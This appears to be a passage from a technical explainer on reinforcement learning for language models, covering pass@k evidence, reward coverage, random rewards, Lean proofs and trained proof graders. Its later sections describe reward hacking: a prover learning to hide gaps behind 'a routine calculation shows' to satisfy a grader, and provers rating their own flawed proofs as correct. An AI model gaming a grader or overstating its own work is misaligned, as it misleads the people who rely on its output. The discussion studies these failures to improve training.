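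A crossing of the pass@k curves doesn't prove that the trained model has lost an ability. If it solved each problem in the harder half with probability 0.01 on each attempt, instead of never, its overall pass@64 would be 74%, still well below the base model's 96%. Its overall pass@512 would be 99.7%, so it takes hundreds of attempts per problem to tell a lost ability from a rare one.

Luck also matters more with many attempts. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve 23% of them within 256 attempts. A language model can guess better because it can often rule out most of the numbers. Unless someone also checks the reasoning, pass@256 therefore counts some problems that the model can't solve by any sound method.

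Large k is still useful in practice when a verifier is available. A programmer with a good set of tests can sample 64 attempts and keep one that passes. Pass@1 is the more relevant measure for someone who needs a single answer and can't check it.

### What would count as a new ability

Li and Liu (2026) say in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that training elicits a capability when it makes answers within the model's reach more likely, and creates one when it brings new answers within reach. An answer is within reach if the model can produce it with a limited amount of sampling and search. Other definitions lead to different conclusions about the same model.

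| A model gains an ability when it | Consequence |
|---|---|
| gives a correct answer a probability above zero for the first time | This never happens, because a softmax gives every string some probability |
| solves a problem that the base model failed k times | The verdict can change with k |
| reliably solves a problem that the base model solved rarely | Most gains from RL count |
| uses a method that the base model never used | Someone has to read and classify the answers |

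Wang and colleagues combine two of these definitions. They count an ability as new if the base model failed all 128 attempts and the trained model succeeds at least 12.5% of the time. Failing 128 times in a row suggests that the base model's true success rate is below about 2.3%, but it could still be well above zero.

Li and Liu's distinction is separate from the one between SFT and RL. SFT on a stronger model's solutions can teach a model to produce new answers, while RL that stays near its starting policy may only make existing answers more common. A sudden jump in accuracy doesn't show that training added an ability, because making existing answers more common can also cause one. At the KL-penalised optimum described earlier, a correct answer that started 1,000 times less likely than a wrong one becomes about a seventh as likely when β is 0.2, and 22 times as likely when β is 0.1.

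They also distinguish rare answers from answers behind a barrier, which the model can reach only through a series of unlikely steps. More sampling finds the rare ones. They suggest search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps to reach those behind a barrier. Their paper presents an argument without experiments and doesn't give a single way to measure which answers are within the model's reach.

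### Evidence that RL selects

The best-known case for selection is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), in which Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base and RL-trained models by pass@k. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues report in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) that the trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up as k increased. Wang and colleagues add that the trained models tended to fall behind at high k, and attribute this to the kind of polarisation in the example above. Yue and colleagues took their results as evidence that RL makes sampling more efficient without extending what the model can solve.

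The experiments by Zhang and colleagues described earlier fit this pattern. RL nearly doubled Qwen3-4B's pass@1 on AIME but left its pass@256 almost unchanged. However, the paper that presented the earlier theorem about correct reasoning argues that RL does extend what a model can solve, once the evaluation takes the reasoning into account. *ProRL* (2025) reports that longer, carefully controlled RL can do so too.

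A smaller experiment provides much weaker evidence than it appears to. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that 200 steps of RL raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had 30 problems, so the trained model solved 19 and the base model 20, a difference that could easily be chance. The trained model also solved none of the ten problems that the base model failed. But if RL made a quarter of such problems solvable, a sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time. Verma acknowledges that 30 problems can't give a tight estimate and that the experiment didn't test longer training.

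*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports a more informative experiment, because the researchers controlled which methods the model could use before RL. They used arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap around after 10, and replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that the model couldn't rely on familiar sums. In evaluation problems, the model is given a starting number and must find the result. For example, starting with 7, adding 3 and multiplying by 4 gives 40, which wraps around to 7. In inversion problems, the model is given the result and must find the starting number.

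A model can work forwards or backwards on either kind of problem. Working forwards suits evaluation problems, because the model can calculate each result in turn. If it works forwards on an inversion problem, it has to carry an unknown through all the steps and solve an equation at the end. Working backwards suits inversion problems, because the model can start from the known result and undo one operation at a time.

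The team fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 solved problems with two to five steps. One version saw only forward solutions, another only backward solutions, and the third a random mixture of both. Each solved about 80% of new problems of the same length. The team then used RL on problems with six to nine steps, rewarding only correct final answers. The table gives accuracy on these longer problems.

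| Methods taught by SFT | All problems, before RL | All problems, after RL | Inversion, after RL | Evaluation, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% | 11.0% | 99.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% | 94.1% | 97.1% |

Before RL, the model that could use both methods chose between them at random. Within about 40 RL steps, it learned to work forwards on evaluation problems and backwards on inversion problems. Neither of the other models developed the method it lacked. On the kind of problem that didn't suit their method, they scored about 11%, little better than the 9% they would get by guessing among 11 symbols. Some of their answers earned rewards, but probably largely for lucky guesses, which contain no method to reinforce.

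This task also shows how misleading a large k can be. Someone guessing at random would solve 99.8% of the problems within 64 attempts.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues call selection the main source of the gain, but their figures suggest that improvement within each method contributed about as much. Before RL, the forward-only model solved 97.1% of the long evaluation problems, and the backward-only model solved 38.9% of the long inversion problems. A model that matched both rates and always chose the right method would have solved about 70% overall. Selection would then account for the rise from 47% to 70%, and better execution of the backward method for the rise from 70% to 95.7%. RL on short problems raised the two-method model to only 60.0% on the long ones and made the one-method models worse, so the harder training problems mattered.

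RL didn't always learn which method suited each problem. When the team raised the learning rate fivefold, the two-method model ended with a reward of 51% to 54% in three of four settings, about what a model with one method would get. It may have settled on a single method too early. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite a related finding from *Echo Chamber* (2025), in which RL converged on one output format from pre-training, not always the best one.

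They also tested the model on problems in which the answer to one part feeds into the next. After SFT on two-part examples, RL improved accuracy on problems with three to five parts. Without two-part examples in SFT, RL did not improve accuracy, although the model could solve the individual parts.

The experiment shows that RL can fail to produce a simple new method even when the method would nearly double the reward. It used a small model, a KL penalty and at most 1,000 training steps, so a larger model or a longer run might do better. Nobody has a full list of the methods that an ordinary pre-trained model can already use, so a method that seems to appear during RL may have already been in the pre-training data.

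### Coverage, sparse rewards and dense rewards

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coverage Principle* that pre-training helps later training mainly through coverage, the probability the model already gives to good answers. In Clay and colleagues' summary of the argument, cross-entropy loss often predicts post-training success poorly, and coverage explains how pre-training contributes to that success.

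Two models can have the same average loss but different coverage. In a hypothetical example, model A gives the correct answer a probability p of 0.01 on every problem, while model B gives it 0.5 on half the problems and 0.0002 on the other half. Both have an average loss (−ln p) of 4.61. But with 500 attempts at each problem, model A would solve 99% of the problems and model B only 55%. RL would therefore have correct answers to reward on almost twice as many problems with model A.

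Clay and colleagues tested the importance of coverage by training models to produce one film quotation, using either a sparse or a dense reward. The sparse reward gave credit only if the whole quotation appeared, with a deduction for extra text. The dense reward also gave partial credit, which was higher when the output needed fewer single-character changes to match the quotation.

| Model | Produces the quotation before RL | After RL with the sparse reward | After RL with the dense reward |
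|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The dense reward helped most where the quotation was rare. Neither reward helped Qwen3-8B, which hadn't produced the quotation once in 10,000 samples. RL worked on that model only after the team used SFT to raise the quotation's probability to 42.8%, and it then raised the probability to 100%.

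The team also tried an AIME 2025 competition problem that asks how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), so one of the two brackets must be zero. The first gives 51 pairs and the second 67. Both include x = y = 0, so a solver who forgets to subtract the duplicate gets 118 instead of the correct answer, 117.

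For this problem, the dense reward came from a 32-billion-parameter language model that checked for five milestones, such as setting up the factorisation and subtracting the overlap. The five milestones were worth 0.6 in total, with later ones worth more. The correct final answer earned 1, and a final answer of 118 earned 0.6. Responses that repeated themselves or weren't in the required format lost credit.

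| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before RL | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| After SFT towards the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| After SFT away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that has almost no probability in the base model, but their results support a narrower claim. The unmodified model had already solved the problem five times in 128 attempts, so RL had correct answers to reward from the start. Every model that started at zero, on either task, stayed at zero under both rewards.

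The model trained away from the answer never reached 117, but its average reward rose to about 0.6 under the dense reward. That is the reward for reaching every milestone without the right final answer, or for answering 118. Partial credit apparently helped the model recover most of the solution, but not the last step.

Low coverage also doesn't fully explain why the sparse reward worked so poorly on the AIME problem. Qwen2-7B started with a similar probability of producing the quotation, 3.5%, but reached 99.9% with a sparse reward after a plateau of about 40 steps. A long mathematical answer has many more irrelevant tokens for RL to reinforce than a short quotation, and a longer run might have helped.

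The AIME result doesn't show that the model became better at mathematics, since the team trained and tested it on the same problem. The five milestones in the dense reward also contained much of the solution. Developers can write such a reward only for a problem that someone knows how to solve. They could use a general model to score the steps instead, though Clay and colleagues note that such models have had mixed results.

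### Why random rewards helped some Qwen models

If RL mainly selects among answers a model can already give, even a poor reward might sometimes improve the model. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao, Li and colleagues, reported that RL with random or incorrect rewards raised Qwen models' scores in mathematics. Clay and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math also reasoned in code more often after this training, and that the gains didn't carry over consistently to other model families, such as OLMo 2. A random reward contains no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must draw on something the model had already learned.

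Clay and colleagues argue that a model samples its likely answers more often, so those answers receive more rewards by chance. If they are mostly right, the score rises. But GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so likely answers also receive more penalties by chance, and the expected update is zero.

When a run uses each set of answers for several updates, clipping may favor likely tokens by letting them gain more than they lose. In the earlier example with ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.9 could rise to 1, but clipping would stop the downward push on it at 0.72.

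Clay and colleagues varied the training prompts while drawing each reward at random between 0 and 1. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several versions of Olmo 3. The Olmo 3 results in the table are for the version after SFT.

| Model | Training prompts | Result of random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 100 in mathematics | Scores rose on two mathematics tests |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10,000 from general chats | One score rose slightly, the other fell |
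| Olmo 3 | 100 in mathematics | School mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%; knowledge and instruction-following fell by two or three points |
| Olmo 3 | 10,000 in mathematics, code and instruction-following | All three scores collapsed at about step 400 |

With the broad sets of prompts, entropy rose in both models, which suggests that training was erasing the differences in probability among their answers. With the 100 mathematics prompts, entropy stayed low in Qwen and fell slightly in Olmo 3. Clay and colleagues conclude that a narrow set of prompts makes a model's likely answers even more likely, and that this helps only if those answers are already right.

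That doesn't fit the Olmo 3 result very well. The model was right 86% of the time on school mathematics before training with random rewards, and its accuracy still fell by more than half. The narrow sets also had a hundredth as many prompts as the broad ones, so the model saw each prompt more often, and they contained only mathematics. Training on 10,000 mathematics prompts, or on 100 mixed ones, would help separate the effects of set size and subject.

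Leaked test problems may partly explain the Qwen results, as the Olmo 3 team's concern about midtraining data suggests. Either way, a gain in a Qwen model's mathematics score is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward, unless the researchers also show that a random reward doesn't produce the same gain. Krishnamurthy and colleagues partly avoided this problem by inventing new symbols for their arithmetic.

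### Adding a teacher's solutions

GRPO learns nothing from problems that the model never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to bring such problems within reach. They ran three rounds of training, each with three steps:

1. They sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find out how many attempts the model needed.
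2. They selected ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts, and ten that it hadn't solved within 256. They then used SFT on a teacher's worked solutions to these 20 problems.
3. They ran GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include enough that the model could sometimes solve.

The team tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

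Even in this study, ordinary RL sometimes raised pass@256. The average change was small, but results varied widely between models. Averaged over the three tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 14.9 points, but Qwen3-8B gained 14.2. On AIME 2025, ordinary RL raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did.

Some of the starting scores look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for reasoning, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on its first attempt. If many answers were cut off or had the wrong format, some of the gains may come from learning to finish and format answers. Cai and colleagues also report that models trained with the curriculum solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed every attempt, but that count is uncertain because it includes 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whereas the model's pass@256 scores imply about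 53.

The results suggest that a little outside help can make RL useful on problems that previously gave it no signal. They can't show that reward alone extended the models' abilities, because the teacher's solutions supplied new information in every round. The main comparison also doesn't include a model that received only the teacher's solutions, so it can't show how much RL added.

### Solving new problems by improving single steps

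Wang and colleagues tested whether RL could make longer problems solvable without a teacher or partial credit. They argue that a model may be able to do each step of a solution and still almost never complete it. If a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.3, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.0024. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the probability of solving the whole problem rises to 0.168.

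To test this, they created four artificial calculation systems. In one, the model combines two three-letter codes by adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, starting from A = 0 and wrapping around after Z. For example, ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB. They used GRPO to train six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on single operations only, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations.

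Of the problems that a base model failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% after training. The average success rate on these newly solved problems was 60%, too high to be luck. Accuracy on whole problems also correlated with the combined accuracy of their steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. RL therefore made some longer problems solvable without training on them.

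This seems to conflict with *Select and Improve*, where RL failed to teach models to solve multi-part problems from scratch. However, the tasks differ. Wang and colleagues' models may already have been able to chain operations and failed mainly because they made too many mistakes along the way. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model was apparently unable to carry a result from one part to the next. They acknowledge that another study found that RL taught models to combine skills.

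Wang and colleagues' models may also have improved partly by learning the expected answer format, since the average reward started near zero even on single operations. More than three-quarters of the previously unsolved problems stayed below the 12.5% threshold.

Training also made the Llama and Gemma models less accurate on certain single operations that they had previously done well, while the Qwen models lost much less accuracy. RL maximises the average reward, so it can reduce accuracy on a few operations if that allows larger gains on others. These losses can go unnoticed when pass@k rises.

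Whether the newly solved problems count as new abilities depends on how many attempts the base model gets. With a success rate of 0.0024, it would have about a 73% chance of failing all of 128 attempts, but a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. For longer problems, no realistic number of attempts would be enough. If a problem had 20 independent steps, raising the accuracy of each from 0.3 to 0.9 would increase the chance of solving it from about 1 in 29 billion to 12%.

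## Proofs as correct answers

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is the right value. The method is wrong, because cancelling the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but 12/24 equals 1/2. A verifier that only compares final answers would still give the first calculation full reward.

When a prompt asks for a number, flawed reasoning tends to lose reward over many samples even if the verifier checks only the final answer. This doesn't work for proofs, because the prompt already contains the conclusion. For example, every attempt to prove that the sum of two odd integers is even can end with "so the sum is even", whatever comes before it. The argument is the answer, so the verifier has to grade it.

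### Whether rewards for final answers improve the reasoning

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to test whether RLVR makes a model's written reasoning something a reader can rely on.

The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is about whether the model's answer depends on what it wrote. The software cuts the reasoning off after k of its T tokens, makes the model answer at once, and records the probability p_k of the answer that the model gave after its full reasoning. It then compares p_k with the final probability p_T, using the JS divergence, and averages over all the cuts:

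CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

If the model would have given the same answer without any reasoning, CIR is close to zero. Suppose instead the probability is 0.25 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second half. With natural logarithms, the divergence between the two is 0.24, so CIR is 0.12.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), is about whether someone else could follow the reasoning. The software deletes the final answer from the text and has another model, GPT-4o mini, work out the answer twice, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if its two answers match and 0 if they don't.

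Yu and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and small calculations. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17, so training had no consistent effect on either measure. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On a task about rearranging matrices, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan that restated the required operations.

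The team also trained the same model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned was on average 5 points less accurate than the one that didn't. On the other tasks it was 18 points more accurate. The model apparently didn't need to reason on the first group of tasks, which would explain why the reward didn't improve its reasoning there.

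This comparison matters because a low CIR is ambiguous. If the probability in the example had jumped to 0.9 after a tenth of the reasoning, and the model had spent the rest checking its result, the reasoning would have mattered just as much, but CIR would be only 0.02. Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid. The calculation with the cancelled sixes could score well on both, since the answer depends on the cancelling and a reader could easily repeat it.

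Two changes to the training helped. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, the team ran SFT before RLVR, using 64 worked explanations from a stronger model, o3-mini, without the final answers. After RLVR, CIR was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR was about 0.65 instead of under 0.1. Accuracy rose as well. Separately, adding CIR or SR to the reward improved the reasoning without reducing accuracy.

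A model could raise its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues measured SR again after removing every paraphrase of the question. They still found an improvement. They had to consider cheating because the reasoning was part of the reward, and the same problem arises whenever a model grades proofs.

### Proofs that a program can check

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that can check proofs written in its formal notation. The statement about odd integers and its proof each take two lines.

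```
theorem odd_sum (a b : ℤ) :
    ∃ c : ℤ, (2*a + 1) + (2*b + 1) = 2*c := by
  use a + b + 1
  ring
```

The first two lines state that for any integers a and b, there is an integer c such that (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2c. The other two lines are tactics, commands that change what remains to be proved. The first supplies a + b + 1 as the value of c, which leaves the equation (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1). The second proves this equation by the ordinary rules of algebra. If the first tactic had supplied a + b instead, the remaining equation would be false and the second tactic would fail.

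Kim and Yun (2026) explain in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* that Lean first works out what each tactic does to the remaining goals and records any errors. A small core program, the kernel, then checks the finished proof. The tactics can be large and complicated because a proof produced by a faulty tactic still has to pass the kernel's check. For RL, the reward can be 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody has to supply a reference proof, and a model can earn the reward with an argument no person has thought of.

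Lean can't check whether the statement is the one that somebody meant. If the second ℤ in the example were ℚ, the symbol for the rational numbers, c could be a fraction. Lean would accept the same proof, but the theorem would no longer be about even numbers, since every integer is twice some rational number. A mistake like this in the training data would reward the model for proving something trivial. Lean also accepts `sorry` in place of a missing proof, with only a warning, so the training software has to reject any answer that contains it.

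Google DeepMind's AlphaProof made this approach famous in 2024. It learned through RL to prove statements in Lean, and together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). People had first translated the competition problems into Lean by hand.

### Rewarding single steps in Lean

A reward of 0 or 1 for the whole proof ignores most of what Lean reports. If the third of five tactics fails, Lean identifies it, and the first two may be sound. Kim and Yun use this information as a dense reward. If Lean accepts the proof, every tactic scores 1. Otherwise, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05, and the failing tactic and all later ones score −0.1. Later tactics count as failures because the model wrote them as a continuation of an invalid proof.

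The first token of each tactic receives the usual GRPO advantage plus the tactic's score minus the group's average whole-proof reward. The tactic's other tokens receive only the usual advantage. The first token usually names the tactic, so it largely determines what the step does. The table shows the advantages when Lean accepts two of eight proofs.

| Token | From the whole proof | From the tactic | Total |
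|---|---|---|---|
| First token of a tactic in an accepted proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| First token of a sound tactic before the first error | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| First token of the failing tactic or a later one | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |
| Any other token in a rejected proof | −0.58 | none | −0.58 |

A sound step in a rejected proof therefore gets no credit. Training penalizes its first token more than the whole-proof reward alone would, and only slightly less than the first token of a faulty step. The scheme makes a bigger difference when Lean rejects all eight proofs. The model then learns nothing from ordinary GRPO, whereas the tactic scores still penalize the failing steps twice as heavily as the sound ones.

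The gains were small. STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter prover, solved 56.7% of problems on the MiniF2F benchmark within 64 attempts before this training, 57.9% after RL with only the whole-proof reward, and 59.2% after RL with both rewards. MiniF2F has 244 test problems, so the gain from adding the second reward was about three problems. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, all three versions solved about 19%. A second prover improved slightly on both benchmarks.

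Kim and Yun also found that the time limit on Lean affects what the model learns. Lean can take a long time to check a complicated proof, and the software counts a proof that exceeds the limit as a failure, so even an exact checker can reject a correct proof. A limit of 5 seconds gave the worst results because even fairly simple proofs often exceeded it. A limit of 15 seconds worked best overall and sometimes beat 30 seconds. Their explanation is that a moderately strict limit favours short proofs.

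### Grading proofs written in prose

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in ordinary language, and so do language models unless asked for something else. In July 2025, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had written prose proofs for that year's IMO problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists graded the proofs. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said of using such proofs for RL, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. A single RL run can easily produce millions of answers.

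In November 2025, DeepSeek published a method that uses a trained model as the grader. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began with 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof. One of DeepSeek's existing models wrote proofs for them and revised its work over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of these proofs on a scale with three values:

| Score | Meaning |
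|---|---|
| 1 | Complete and rigorous, with every step justified |
| 0.5 | Sound overall, with minor errors or missing details |
| 0 | A fatal error or a serious gap |

The team used RL to train a verifier on these scores. The verifier reads a problem, a proof and the marking rules, lists any faults, and ends with a score. Its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's, provided that it follows the required format. It therefore gets half the maximum reward for giving 0.5 to a proof that the expert scored 0.

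This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns full reward even if every fault it lists is imaginary. As with the cancelled sixes, faulty reasoning can earn full reward by reaching the right answer. The team therefore trained a second grader, a meta-verifier, to check the verifier's work. Experts scored a set of the verifier's reports on how accurate and well justified their criticisms were, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those scores. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score.

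The reports' average quality on held-out proofs, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted the experts' proof scores as accurately as before. However, the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, so some of the increase may come from reports that the meta-verifier rates highly but an expert wouldn't.

### Training a prover against the grader

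Shao and colleagues next trained a prover by GRPO, with the verifier's score as its reward. They noticed that when the prover had to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find a mistake. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

R = 0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

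The second part is high only if the prover's score for its own proof is close to the verifier's score and the meta-verifier scores the explanation highly. Any answer in the wrong format gets zero. If the meta-verifier gives full marks, the rewards are as follows.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
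| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The prover earns a reward of 0.24 for admitting that its proof has failed and at least 0.76 for a correct proof, so it has no incentive to give up on a problem it could solve. Its best strategy is to look for mistakes while writing and fix them before finishing.

As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder for the verifier to find in one reading. The team needed new scored proofs to keep up, and experts needed more and more time to score them. So they automated the scoring:

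1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks it several times and accepts it by majority vote.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof gets 1. The team discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely. Repeated readings help a lot if the verifier sometimes detects a mistake. For instance, if each reading has a 10% chance of catching a particular error, the chance that 64 independent readings all miss it is about 0.1%. But if the verifier can't identify why a step is wrong, it may miss the error every time.

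For the hardest competitions, the model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and checked each proof 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. Experts marked the final proofs.

| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, with part marks on a fifth |
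| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates in North America) | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

These results are much better evidence than the team's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, because people marked the competition proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 did best in every category of that comparison, but the marks came from the verifier it had trained against. In the competitions, though, the model used a very large amount of computation for each problem, and its work in the final rounds included thousands of analyses as well as proofs.

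### Cheaper labels for proof graders

Shao and colleagues needed experts to get started. Two later projects tried to train graders with much less human marking.

The main problem for Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *ProofVerifier* was a shortage of realistic bad proofs, because competition books print only good solutions. So the team had several language models write proofs from scratch, rephrase published solutions, or fill in blanked-out key steps. The last method produced subtle gaps much like the ones people leave. Three models then gave a total of five verdicts on each proof, and the team kept the proof only if all five agreed.

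People checked a small sample from each combination of problem source, writing method and model, and the team discarded the whole combination if the checkers disagreed too often with the models' verdicts. Of the 30 combinations, 18 passed, with an average agreement of 94.3%. The final training set had 20,904 proofs and took less than 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours or more for marking everything by hand. About one label in 18 may still be wrong. Requiring five matching verdicts also removes the proofs that are hardest to judge, the ones a grader most needs to learn from.

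The trained graders were tested by Yang and colleagues on 238 proofs with human labels.

| Grader | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 71.6% | 76.8% |
| 14 billion parameters | 71.9% | 79.0% |
| 32 billion parameters | 72.5% | 82.4% |

The largest grader is useful, since calling every proof correct would score 59% on this test, but it still misjudges more than one proof in six.

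Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, use Lean to train a grader for proofs written in English. They ask a Claude model to prove a theorem in numbered steps and to write each step in both ordinary English and Lean. The model doesn't receive Lean's output, so it can't repair its mistakes. Lean then checks the formal steps in order. The English steps before the first failure get the label "correct", and the failing step and all later ones get "incorrect". A second model call tries to identify failures that come only from Lean's syntax. The grader trains only on the English text and the labels.

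The dataset has 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps, and no person labelled any of them. The team used it to train Qwen3-4B as a grader with GRPO. The share of 200 held-out proofs that the model labelled correctly at every step rose from 48.2% to 74.7%. Training the same model on PRM800K, an older dataset of about 800,000 human labels for steps in short solutions, raised the share to 60.3%. The table includes four benchmarks from other teams, each with its own measure of accuracy.

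| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM's held-out proofs | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The labels are noisy, however. When Claude Opus 5 read a sample without seeing the labels, it disputed only one of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. The team then removed the types of failure that seemed to come from Lean rather than from the mathematics. In the two largest types they kept, the judge still considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. The held-out proofs come from the same process, so part of the rise to 74.7% may reflect learning which sound steps the process tends to reject. The gains on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better evidence that the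 grader learned something about proofs in general, although part of the Hard2Verify gain probably comes from learning to use the required format.

In practice, the improvement is still modest. When the grader picked one proof out of 16 for an IMO-level problem, the proof was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

The team also trained the same model to solve problems, rewarding it for correct final answers. Its accuracy on validation problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its proof grading did not improve. That agrees with Shao and colleagues' observation that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws.

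### How a prover learns to satisfy a flawed grader

RL raises the probability of whatever proofs the grader accepts, correct or not. Suppose a prover writes three kinds of proof, and the grader accepts each kind at a different rate.

| Kind of proof | Share at the start | Accepted by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 20% | 90% |
| With an obvious error | 75% | 10% |
| With a gap hidden behind "a routine calculation shows" | 5% | 95% |

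At the start, the grader accepts about 30% of all proofs. The average reward is 0.60 above the mean for a valid proof and 0.65 above it for one with a hidden gap, so training at first improves the prover by making both kinds more common and obvious errors less common. But without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward writes only proofs with hidden gaps, because the grader accepts 95% of those and 90% of valid proofs. The grader's scores would keep rising while the share of valid proofs fell to zero.

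Real graders can be much worse than this one. On IMO-GradingBench, where about 30% of the proofs are correct, the grader trained on PRM800K accepted about 79% of all proofs. It must therefore have accepted at least 70% of the flawed ones, even if it accepted every correct one. A prover trained against this grader would gain little reward by fixing its mistakes.

Graders trained by RL can exploit their own rewards as well. Yang and colleagues rewarded theirs for the right verdict, which a random guess earns about half the time. Early in training, the graders tended to accept proofs and add only a short comment, since a rejection requires a longer explanation of what is wrong. GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length, so a short acceptance that happened to be right had a stronger effect per token than a careful rejection. Weighting all tokens equally, as DAPO does, made the graders' answers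 long and repetitive instead. A mixture of the two, with 60% of the weight on GRPO's method, kept the length stable.

Yang and colleagues also saw graders repeat phrases or stop mid-thought but still reach the right verdict. Rewarding these answers made them more common, and training often collapsed within 5 to 10 steps. The team added a second model that checks only for garbled or repetitive text and cancels the reward when it finds any.

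Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues instead designed the reward to discourage graders from giving every step the same label. For a proof with an error, they multiply the share of correct steps that the grader labels correct by the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. This product makes up 70% of the reward, and the overall verdict makes up the rest. If the last two of six steps are wrong, a grader that flags only the sixth gets 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. A grader that calls every step correct gets 0. One that calls every step incorrect gets 0.3 for its verdict, but it gets 0 on every valid proof.

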